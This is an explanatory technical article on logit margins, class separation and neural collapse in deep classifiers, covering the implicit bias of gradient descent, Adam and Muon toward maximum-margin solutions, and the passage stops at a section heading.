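# How logit margins and class separation shape features, robustness and calibration in deep classifiers

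## What are logit margins and class separation?

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the difference between one class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. Class separation is how tightly the network's internal representations of each class, which it computes before the logits, cluster relative to the spread of all the representations. Training tends to increase both the margin and the separation, and researchers have credited both with making classifiers harder to fool and more reliable. How much credit either deserves depends a good deal on which margin is measured, because "margin" refers to several quantities that can change independently.

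The idea of a margin predates deep learning. The support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik described in 1995, separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training example. The distance to that example is the margin. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, recount how Schapire and colleagues (1998) tied the success of boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a weighted vote, to larger margins across the training set. They also recount how Reyzin and Schapire (2006) showed that a comparison of margins must control for the complexity of the classifier.

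A support vector machine's margin has a simple formula, but the exact distance to a deep network's curved boundary in input space is intractable to compute. Practitioners usually measure gaps between output scores instead. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) stress in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the two quantities are very different despite their similar names. The output gap is easy to compute exactly, but the input distance is often the one of practical interest, because no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the prediction.

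### From features to a loss

It helps to cut the network in two, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) do in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. The first part, the feature extractor, turns an input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the feature. The second part is a single linear layer, with a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and it computes the logits:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

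The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so its value depends only on the differences between logits.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, write it as two terms, $-z_y$ and $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The first falls as the correct logit rises, and the second holds all the logits down. Taking $z_y$ inside the logarithm gives a form that Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, and which contains nothing but gaps between the correct class and its rivals:

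$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Big)$$

### The true margin and the predicted margin

The true margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others:

$$m = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$$

It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. (Le and colleagues count a tie as an error.)

The true margin brackets the loss. In the sum above, the strongest rival contributes exactly $e^{-m}$, and each of the other $K-2$ rivals contributes something positive but no larger. The whole sum therefore lies between $e^{-m}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m}$, a bound that Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) prove in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, and it follows that

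$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-m}\big)$$

The loss equals the upper limit when all the rival classes have the same logit. It approaches the lower limit when one rival's logit is far above the others. With two classes, the limits are equal, so the margin alone determines the loss.

The bounds are far apart when there are many classes. With a margin of 3 and 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs), the loss can be anywhere from 0.049 to 3.93. The probability of the correct class can therefore be as high as 0.95 or as low as 0.02. Setting $m = 0$ in the bounds shows that any loss below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct prediction and any loss of $\log K$ or more guarantees an error, while a loss in between can occur with a correct or an incorrect prediction.

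This slack arises because the loss depends on every rival class, while the margin depends only on the strongest. For this reason, *MCEL* (2026), a paper on networks that tolerate hardware errors, describes cross-entropy as having a softer margin than the hard margin of a support vector machine. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) makes this precise with a soft margin $q = -\log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}$. Cross-entropy is then exactly $\log(1 + e^{-q})$, the two-class formula with $q$ in place of $m$. The soft margin always lies between $m - \log(K-1)$ and $m$.

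Computing the true margin requires the correct label, which a classifier in use does not have. The predicted margin replaces the correct class with the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\hat m = z_{\hat y} - \max_{k \neq \hat y} z_k$$

The predicted margin is never negative. It equals the true margin when the prediction is correct, but not when it is wrong. For example, if the logits are (4, 1, 0) and the third class is correct, the predicted margin is 3 and the true margin is −4. Morosini and colleagues use this difference to explain why, in their training logs, the predicted margin on test images keeps growing while calibration gets worse. Some of that growth can come from test images that the network misclassifies with increasing confidence. The average predicted margin is therefore poor evidence of progress unless one also looks at accuracy.

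### Why raw size means little

If three classes have the logits (4, 1, 0), the margin is 3 and the softmax gives the top class a probability of about 0.94. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer changes the logits to (8, 2, 0), the margin to 6 and the top probability to about 0.997. This doesn't change the decision on any input, because doubling all the logits never changes which one is largest. Two networks can therefore make the same decisions even if one has a margin of 3 and the other a margin of 6.

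So a logit margin needs a scale. One option is to divide it by a power of the size of the network's weights, which gives the normalised margin used in the theory of training. A more geometric option is to convert the margin into a distance.

In feature space this is easy, because the last layer is linear. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of feature vectors where their logits tie, a flat surface with the equation $(w_i - w_j) \cdot v + (b_i - b_j) = 0$. At the actual feature $h(x)$ the left-hand side equals $z_i - z_j$. Moving the feature by a vector $\eta$ changes it by $(w_i - w_j) \cdot \eta$, which can be at most $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$ times the length of $\eta$. Closing the gap therefore takes a step at least as long as

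$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

and a step of exactly this length is enough if it points straight at the boundary. The feature-space margin is the smallest $d_{ij}$ over all rivals $j$ of the predicted class $i$. Doubling the last layer doubles the numerator and the denominator alike, so the distance stays put.

The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest decision boundary. For example, in a classifier with two-dimensional features, classes A, B and C could have weight vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3) and biases 5, 3 and 2. For a feature at the origin, the logits equal the biases, so the network predicts A, with B behind by 2 and C behind by 3. The distance to each boundary with A is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. That length is 1 for B and 3 for C, so the boundary with B is at distance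 2 and the boundary with C is at distance 1. At (0, 1), A and C tie at 5 while B is still at 3.

Ngnawé and colleagues note that the predicted margin is proportional to the feature-space margin only when all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart. A trained network may come close to meeting this condition or fall far short of it. Checking takes almost no computation, since the weight differences are the same for every input.

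Distances in feature space also depend on an arbitrary scale. Jiang and colleagues point out that in a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, one layer's weights can be multiplied by a positive constant and the next layer's divided by it without changing the network's outputs. Distances at the layer in between, however, grow by that constant. They therefore divide each distance by the overall spread of the features at that layer. They tested this on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. All three had a training accuracy close to 100%, but their test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, and the rescaled distances on the training images were larger in the networks with higher test accuracy. This was an easy comparison, because the network with the lowest test accuracy had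 been trained on data with 20% of the labels corrupted. Still, it shows that distances on training images can carry information about test accuracy that training accuracy lacks.

### Margins in the input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that someone has chosen in order to change the classifier's prediction. The input margin is the size of the smallest change that succeeds:

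$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\lVert \delta \rVert : \hat y(x + \delta) \neq \hat y(x)\}$$

It requires no label, only the network's own prediction. The difficulty is the search. Elsayed and colleagues approximate the answer by treating the logits as linear around $x$, which gives

$$\tilde d_{ij} = \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_q}$$

where the gradients measure how fast each logit changes with the input. The subscript $q$ marks a companion norm that depends on how one measures the perturbation. If size means the largest change to any single pixel, for example, the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient differences. Replace the input with the feature vector and the gradients become the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, so the formula turns into the feature-space distance above, and there it is exact. For the input it is only as good as the assumption that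 the network stays nearly linear all the way to the boundary.

The alternative is to estimate the input margin by attacking the network. Any successful perturbation gives an upper bound on the margin, since a smaller one may exist. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins this way for 10,000 test images per dataset, then checked the estimates against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a limit of 8/255 of the pixel range. For each network, they compared the accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above the limit. On average the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, its hundred-class counterpart. That is close enough for research, but the method takes too much computation for a classifier that must judge each new input in real time. Researchers are therefore interested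 in margin consistency, the property that the predicted margin, which takes little computation, ranks inputs in the same order as the input margin.

The robust margin fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and looks for the worst true margin within that limit $\varepsilon$:

$$m_\varepsilon(x, y) = \inf_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} m(x + \delta, y)$$

A positive value means that the network classifies the input correctly under every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$. An attack again gives only an upper limit on this value. A guaranteed lower limit requires a bound on how fast the logits can change, such as a Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training, which *S2O* (2026) describes as one of the most effective defences, tries to increase the value indirectly by training the network on inputs that have been perturbed, within a set limit, to raise the loss.

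In the table, a forward pass is one run of the network on one input.

| Margin | Needs the correct label? | Cost | Effect of doubling the last layer's weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | One forward pass | Doubles |
| Predicted | No | One forward pass | Doubles |
| Feature-space | No | One forward pass, plus weight differences computed once | None |
| Input | No | Intractable exactly; an attack gives an upper limit | None |
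| Robust | Yes | Intractable exactly; an attack gives an upper limit | Doubles |

### Class separation

Margins belong to single inputs. Class separation belongs to a whole dataset, and it depends on the features alone, without the last layer. Kornblith and colleagues define it through cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, 2 if they are opposite. Their index is

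$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between examples of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of examples, with equal weight for every class. Both averages include the pairing of each example with itself.

Suppose one class has two examples with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and another has two with features (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). In each class, the two examples are at distance 0.2 from each other and 0 from themselves, so the average within-class distance is 0.1. The four distances between examples in different classes are 1, 1.6, 0.4 and 1, which average 1. Half of all pairs are within a class and half are across classes, so the overall average is 0.55, and $R^2$ is 1 − 0.1/0.55, or about 0.82.

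For comparison, Kornblith and colleagues measured an index of 0.349 on the ImageNet training set for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy. The same architecture trained with a squared-error loss had an index of 0.845. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (77.0% and 77.2%), so networks can perform equally well and still arrange their features very differently.

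Because cosine distance depends only on angles, multiplying all the features by a constant leaves $R^2$ unchanged. The index is also relative, so it can be high even when classes are close together. If every feature of one class points in exactly one direction and every feature of another points in a direction five degrees away, the average within-class distance is zero and $R^2$ is 1, its maximum. With features and weight vectors of length 1, weights along the class directions and no biases, the logit margin in that case is about 0.004. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a thousand raises the margin to nearly 4 without changing the features or $R^2$.

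## Why does training keep enlarging the margin?

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. The loss contains a positive term for every rival class, so it stays above zero however large the margins become. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases then doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example. With two classes, doubling a margin from 3 to 6 cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025, and doubling it again to 12 cuts it to 0.000006. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Because a further step can always lower the loss here, the weights and the raw margins keep growing.

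As training continues, gradient descent increases the scale of the weights and also turns them, very slowly, towards a particular direction. Only the change in direction can alter the classifier's decisions. This turn is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data.

### The linear case

The mathematics is clearest for a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and no bias. Only the difference between the two logits matters, so one weight vector $w$ is enough, and the true margin on an input $x$ with label $y$ is $y\,(w \cdot x)$. Flipping the sign of every input in the negative class simplifies the margin to $w \cdot x_n$ for each example $n$. The data are linearly separable if some vector $w_*$ makes all these products positive.

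Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, first show that the weights must grow without limit. Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of every $x_n$ to $w$, and every $x_n$ has a positive inner product with the separating vector $w_*$. These contributions can't cancel, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero, which can happen here only if the weights go to infinity.

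A model with one weight $w$ and one training example shows how slowly the margin grows. If the input is 1, the margin is $w$. Let the loss be $e^{-w}$, which is almost identical to cross-entropy when the margin is large. With very small gradient descent steps, $w$ follows the equation $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, so $w = \log(t + c)$, where the starting point sets the constant $c$. The loss is then $1/(t+c)$. Late in training, doubling the training time halves the loss but adds only about 0.69 to the margin.

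With many examples, the step is proportional to

$$\sum_n e^{-w \cdot x_n}\, x_n$$

so each example's influence shrinks exponentially with its margin. Suppose one example has a margin of 1 per unit of weight length and another has a margin of 2. When the weight vector has length 5, the first example's factor is $e^5$, or about 148, times the second's. At length 10 it is about 22,000 times as large. Eventually almost all the movement comes from the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors. The earlier movement becomes negligible beside the growing total, so the direction of $w$ approaches a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. That property identifies the solution of the support vector machine:

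$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

Soudry and colleagues prove that $w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$, where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\log \log t$ for the rest. The direction of the weights therefore converges to the maximum-margin separator from any starting point.

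In one synthetic dataset, the support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and (-0.5, -1.5) and (-1.5, -0.5) in the other. A weight vector along (1, 0) classifies all four correctly but leaves two of them only 0.5 from the boundary. A weight vector along (1, 1) puts all four 1.41 from the boundary, and gradient descent converges to this direction.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is slow. The loss falls as $1/t$, but the error in the direction generally falls only as $1/\log t$, so halving the error that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The result carries over to cross-entropy with more than two classes, where, for almost every separable dataset, the weight vectors converge in direction to the set with the smallest total squared length that gives every example a true margin of at least 1. The result depends on the exponential tail of the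 loss. Soudry and colleagues report a follow-up proof that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin separator.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with no penalty on the weights. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the norm is the length of the last layer's weights treated as a single vector.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
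|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The linear theory predicts this pattern, since growing weights increase the magnitude of both the positive margins on correctly classified images and the negative margins on misclassified ones. The run is weaker evidence that late margin growth improves accuracy, because validation error fell by 3.3 percentage points up to epoch 400 and by only 0.2 points over the next 3,600 epochs.

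### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The linear theorem applies directly to the last layer of a deep network if the features stop changing and are linearly separable. In practice, the features also change during training, and late in training they tend to gather at their class means, a pattern called neural collapse. A theory of the whole network therefore has to account for changes in all the weights together.

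Most of the progress has come from studying homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^L$, for every input. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases has this property, because each layer contributes one factor of $c$ and scaling a ReLU's input by $c$ scales its output by $c$. A bias in a middle layer would break this property, because it passes through fewer layers than the input does and picks up fewer factors of $c$.

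Let $m_n(\theta)$ be the true margin on training example $n$. The normalised margin is the smallest of these divided by the matching power of the weight norm:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n m_n(\theta)}{\lVert \theta \rVert^L}$$

Suppose a network of degree 3 has a weight norm of 10 and a smallest margin of 5. Its normalised margin is $5/10^3$, or 0.005. Doubling all the weights raises the norm to 20 and multiplies the raw margin by $2^3 = 8$, to 40. The normalised margin is then $40/20^3$, still 0.005, so it can increase only if the direction of the weights changes.

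Lyu and Li prove that it does increase, in a slightly smoothed form, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. It has four assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous in its weights.
- Its outputs satisfy a mild regularity condition, which ReLU networks meet.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
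- At some moment the total training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is correctly classified. For cross-entropy, a total below $\log 2$ is enough.

From then on, the smoothed normalised margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero and the weight norm tends to infinity. The smoothing replaces the smallest margin with $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the total exponential loss. With $N$ training examples, this changes the normalised margin by at most $\log N / \lVert\theta\rVert^L$, which tends to zero as the weights grow.

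The proof splits the motion of the weights into lengthening and turning. Write $s$ for the logarithm of the weight norm, $u$ for the direction of the weights and $g$ for the logarithm of the smoothed normalised margin. Their rates of change satisfy

$$g'(t)\, s'(t) \ge L\, \lVert u'(t) \rVert^2$$

The length of the weight vector is always increasing at this stage, so $s'(t)$ is positive. This means $g'(t)$ is also positive whenever the weights change direction, so the smoothed margin increases.

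For ordinary gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size, Lyu and Li's proof requires the network's output to be a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU. Their experiments went beyond the proof. They trained convolutional networks, with and without biases, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The normalised margin kept rising in both networks, but it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the step size as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. By then the loss was below $10^{-800}$, far too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic to represent.

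The margin can keep rising without the weights settling on one direction. Lyu and Li describe a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, exclude such cases by requiring the network to be "definable", a technical condition that rules out endless oscillation and that standard layers satisfy. They then prove that the path traced by $\theta / \lVert\theta\rVert$ has finite length, so the direction converges. The margin of every training example, divided by $\lVert\theta\rVert^L$, therefore converges too. If the network's gradients also vary regularly enough, the direction of steepest descent lines up with the weights, so late training mostly scales them up.

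### Does training find the largest margin?

Maximising the normalised margin is the same as finding the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } m_n(\theta) \ge 1 \text{ for every } n$$

Lyu and Li show that any direction in which the weights converge is the direction of a KKT point of this problem (the initials stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker). For a smooth two-class network, a KKT point is a setting of the weights that satisfies the constraints and has the form

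$$\theta = \sum_n \lambda_n \nabla m_n(\theta), \qquad \lambda_n \ge 0$$

where $\lambda_n$ is zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1. It is the deep counterpart of the combination of support vectors in the linear case, with the gradients of the margins in place of the inputs. At such a point, no small change to the weights shortens them to first order while keeping every margin at 1 or more.

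For a linear classifier, maximising the margin is a convex problem, so every KKT point is optimal. A deep network's constraints are not convex, so a KKT point may not be optimal. In *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) compares convergence to a KKT point with reaching a point of zero gradient in ordinary minimisation, which may not even be a local minimum.

Even in a very small network, gradient flow can fail to reach the largest normalised margin. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU units, no biases and output $v_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 \cdot x) + v_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot x)$. The training set consists of (3, 1) and (−3, 1), both labelled +1, and the initial weights are $w_1 = (0, 1)$, $w_2 = (0, -1)$ and $v_1 = v_2 = 1$. The second unit outputs zero on both examples, so it receives no gradient and never changes. The first unit's weights grow without limit and,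 by symmetry, $w_1$ keeps pointing along (0, 1). The normalised margin tends to 0.5. A network with one unit pointing at each example would have a normalised margin of 0.79, but gradient flow never reaches it from this start.

The limit in this example is not even a local maximum of the normalised margin, because giving the second unit a tiny weight towards (−3, 1) and tilting the first slightly towards (3, 1) would increase the margin. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, prove that for some datasets a two-layer ReLU network has a positive probability of ending at such a point even when its initial weights are random.

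The theorems give stronger results for some networks. Fully connected networks without any nonlinearity always reach the largest margin, at any depth. Two-layer ReLU networks reach at least a local maximum if no weights are shared and every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every training example at the KKT point. This guarantee fails for convolutional networks because they share weights. Gradient descent therefore maximises the margin for linear classifiers, but for most deep networks the theorems show only that the margin rises towards a stationary value.

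### Why the normalised margin is not an input distance

For a linear classifier, dividing the margin by the weight norm gives the distance from the input to the boundary, but normalising a deep network's margin by its weights does not generally give this distance. Consider a network with one hidden unit and output $v\,\text{ReLU}(ux)$. With $u = v = 1$, the output at $x = 3$ is 3 and the squared weight norm is 2, so the normalised margin is 1.5. Changing the weights to $u = 4$ and $v = 1/4$ leaves the function and every input's distance to the boundary the same, but the squared norm rises to about 16 and the normalised margin falls to 0.19.

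Lyu and Li also define a version of the normalised margin that divides by the product of the layers' norms, so it does not depend on how scale is shared between layers. Converting a margin into a distance in input space still requires knowing how fast the output changes with the input. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and for fully connected ReLU networks the normalised margin is itself such a bound. However, raising a lower bound does not necessarily increase the distance itself. Lyu and Li measured larger input distances after longer training, but other theorists have proved that margin maximisation can favour networks that small perturbations fool.

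### Different optimisers, different margins

The Euclidean norm appears in these theorems because gradient descent is steepest descent in that norm. Among all steps of a given size, steepest descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest to first order, and the choice of norm defines size. If size means the largest change to any single weight, the method is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If size means the sum of the absolute changes, the method is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

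Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, keep Lyu and Li's main assumptions but measure the margin in each method's own norm instead of the Euclidean norm. They prove that for each of these methods, once the loss is low enough, the smoothed margin never decreases, and any limiting direction of the weights is that of a KKT point of the corresponding margin-maximization problem.

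The choice of norm can change which solution has the larger normalised margin. On the input (1, 2/3), the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) both give a raw margin of 1. For (1, 0), the normalised margin is 1 in all three norms. For (0.6, 0.6), it is 1.18 when the raw margin is divided by the Euclidean norm, 1.67 when divided by the largest entry, and 0.83 when divided by the sum of the entries. Gradient descent and sign descent therefore favour (0.6, 0.6), while coordinate descent favours the sparser (1, 0).

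It took longer to settle which margin Adam maximises. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so its steps resemble those of sign descent. It adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Late in training, the gradients become smaller than this constant, and Adam then behaves more like gradient descent. Earlier proofs kept the constant and therefore concluded that Adam maximises the Euclidean margin.

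Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell apart two MNIST digits. With its default settings, Adam first raised the margin that sign descent maximises, then lowered it and slowly raised the Euclidean margin. This change came only after the loss had fallen below $10^{-7}$, long after accuracy had levelled off, so a typical run would probably stop before reaching it.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, leave out the constant and prove that the limiting direction is then a KKT point for the largest-entry norm. They call the corresponding margin the $\ell_\infty$ margin, while Tsilivis and colleagues call it the $\ell_1$ margin, after the dual norm. They also cover Muon, a newer optimiser that averages the gradient of each weight matrix and then sets all the singular values of that average to 1. For Muon, the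 relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer, meaning the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch a unit vector.

These proofs require more assumptions than Lyu and Li's. The network must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the step size must shrink at a suitable rate. Gronich and Vardi also assume, without proof, that the weights converge in direction to a positive margin. Their experiments support this assumption. They trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even until the loss reached $10^{-8}$, and the cosine similarity between the current and final weights stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of training. Gradient descent with normalised steps reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins. The same pattern appeared with ReLU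 networks, which the theorem does not cover.

A comparison of normalised margins across optimisers therefore depends on the norm, and each optimiser tends to do best when margins are measured in its own norm. A larger margin in the matching norm does not guarantee a better classifier either. In experiments on synthetic data, Tsilivis and colleagues found that the coordinate-descent runs with the best test accuracy did not always have the largest margins for that method.

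### Residual networks, finite training and weight decay

Many modern networks are not homogeneous. Residual networks, for example, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a network with output $a \cdot (x + W\,\text{ReLU}(Ux))$, the part that passes through all three sets of weights has degree 3, but the skip path $a \cdot x$ has degree 1. If the two parts contribute 5 and 2 to the output, doubling the weights changes these to 40 and 4, so dividing the output by a single power of the weight norm cannot cancel both changes.

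Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins also converged in a DenseNet, an image network with skip connections and biases, but they had no proof. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later gave a proof for a broad class of "near-homogeneous" networks, including some with residual connections. In these networks, the departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the leading part of the output. They proved that, for two-class problems with an exponential loss, the normalised margin rises almost steadily and the weights converge in direction to a KKT point.

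The starting condition is stricter here, because the loss must fall below a threshold that gets lower the further the network is from homogeneous, and classifying every example correctly is no longer enough. The margin problem in the limit also keeps only the leading part of the network. In the example above, that is the degree-3 part, so the theorem describes a limit in which the skip connection no longer matters. Residual networks trained for an ordinary length of time are probably far from that limit.

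Results about the limit may not describe homogeneous networks trained for a finite time either. The guarantee of reaching a KKT point in the limit holds for any initial weights, but Vardi's survey describes a class of linear networks in which the initial weights still affect the solution if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$. When the initial weights are large relative to that loss, a different norm governs the solution than in the limit. Slow convergence is less of a problem for accuracy than it might seem, since Vardi also reports a proof that linear classifiers achieve a good margin on most training examples long before they approach the maximum-margin direction.

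Weight decay changes the problem more directly by penalising large weights, for example by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. The total then has a minimum at finite weights. For a single example with input 1 and loss $e^{-w}$, the minimum is where $e^{-w} = 2\lambda w$. The margin $w$ stops growing at about 2.9 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and at about 6.6 with $\lambda = 0.0001$.

At a finite scale, examples other than the support vectors keep some influence. When the smallest margin is 2.9, an example with twice that margin still has a factor about 5% as large as a support vector's. This is why, as Soudry and colleagues note, a fixed penalty generally does not produce the maximum-margin separator. The solution approaches that separator only as the penalty shrinks to zero, which Rosset and colleagues proved for linear models in 2004 and Wei and colleagues extended to homogeneous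 networks in 2019.

AdamW, the version of Adam with built-in weight decay, has a different guarantee. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 proof by Xie and Li that its limit points are KKT points of the training loss itself, subject to a cap on the size of the largest weight. This cap also limits the raw margins on a fixed training set.

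## Does a growing margin gather features into clusters?

Late in training, gradient descent tends to raise the normalised margin, but the theorems behind that result are about the weights as a whole, not the features. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured the features of image classifiers as training continued past the point of zero training error. The features of each class gathered around their average, and the class averages spread out into a symmetric arrangement. They called this pattern neural collapse.

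In a simplified model where training can place every feature anywhere, this clustered arrangement is the one with the largest margin, so a growing margin produces clusters. In real networks, how tight the clusters are depends on the task, the loss, the depth and the optimiser, and they are much looser on new images than on training images.

### The four parts of neural collapse

Let $h_{ic}$ be the feature of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean feature of that class and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. Two covariance matrices describe the spread within classes and the spread between them:

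$$\Sigma_W = \text{Avg}_{i,c}\,(h_{ic} - \mu_c)(h_{ic} - \mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \text{Avg}_c\,(\mu_c - \mu_G)(\mu_c - \mu_G)^\top$$

Papyan and colleagues define four properties, NC1 to NC4, which a network approaches as training continues:

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class converge to the class mean, so $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- NC2, simplex arrangement: the vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to $-1/(K-1)$.
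- NC3, self-duality: the last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means. If $M$ is the matrix with columns $\mu_c - \mu_G$, then $W^\top/\lVert W\rVert - M/\lVert M\rVert \to 0$.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the network predicts whichever class has the mean closest to the feature.

The cosine in NC2 is the lowest that every pair among $K$ vectors can share. If $K$ unit vectors have the same cosine $q$ between every pair, their sum has squared length $K + K(K-1)q$, which cannot be negative, so $q$ is at least $-1/(K-1)$. At this minimum, the angle between each pair is 120° for three classes, 96.4° for ten and barely more than 90° for a thousand.

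Features can grow or shrink as a whole, so researchers measure NC1 relative to the spread between classes. Two common measures are $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\text{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$ and $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/K$, where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. If two classes lie on a line with means at −1 and 1, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first measure is 0.01.

Neural collapse would also make the predicted margin proportional to the feature-space margin, because NC2 and NC3 together imply that all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart.

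Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models from three network families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets with a range of learning rates. They used cross-entropy, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and weight decay, but no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. For each dataset and architecture, they analysed the model with the lowest final test error. After training accuracy passed 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet), the class means kept becoming more equal in length, the cosines between them kept approaching $-1/(K-1)$, and the weight vectors kept turning towards the means.

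The within-class spread also fell, but to very different levels across datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in these experiments was around $10^{-4}$ on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and above 1 on the ImageNet subset, the hardest. The ImageNet features therefore had not collapsed to points in any ordinary sense.

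Papyan and colleagues also found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial perturbations improved as collapse progressed. But they compared each network with a less-trained version of itself, so the improvements may be due to other effects of longer training.

### Why the largest margin requires clusters

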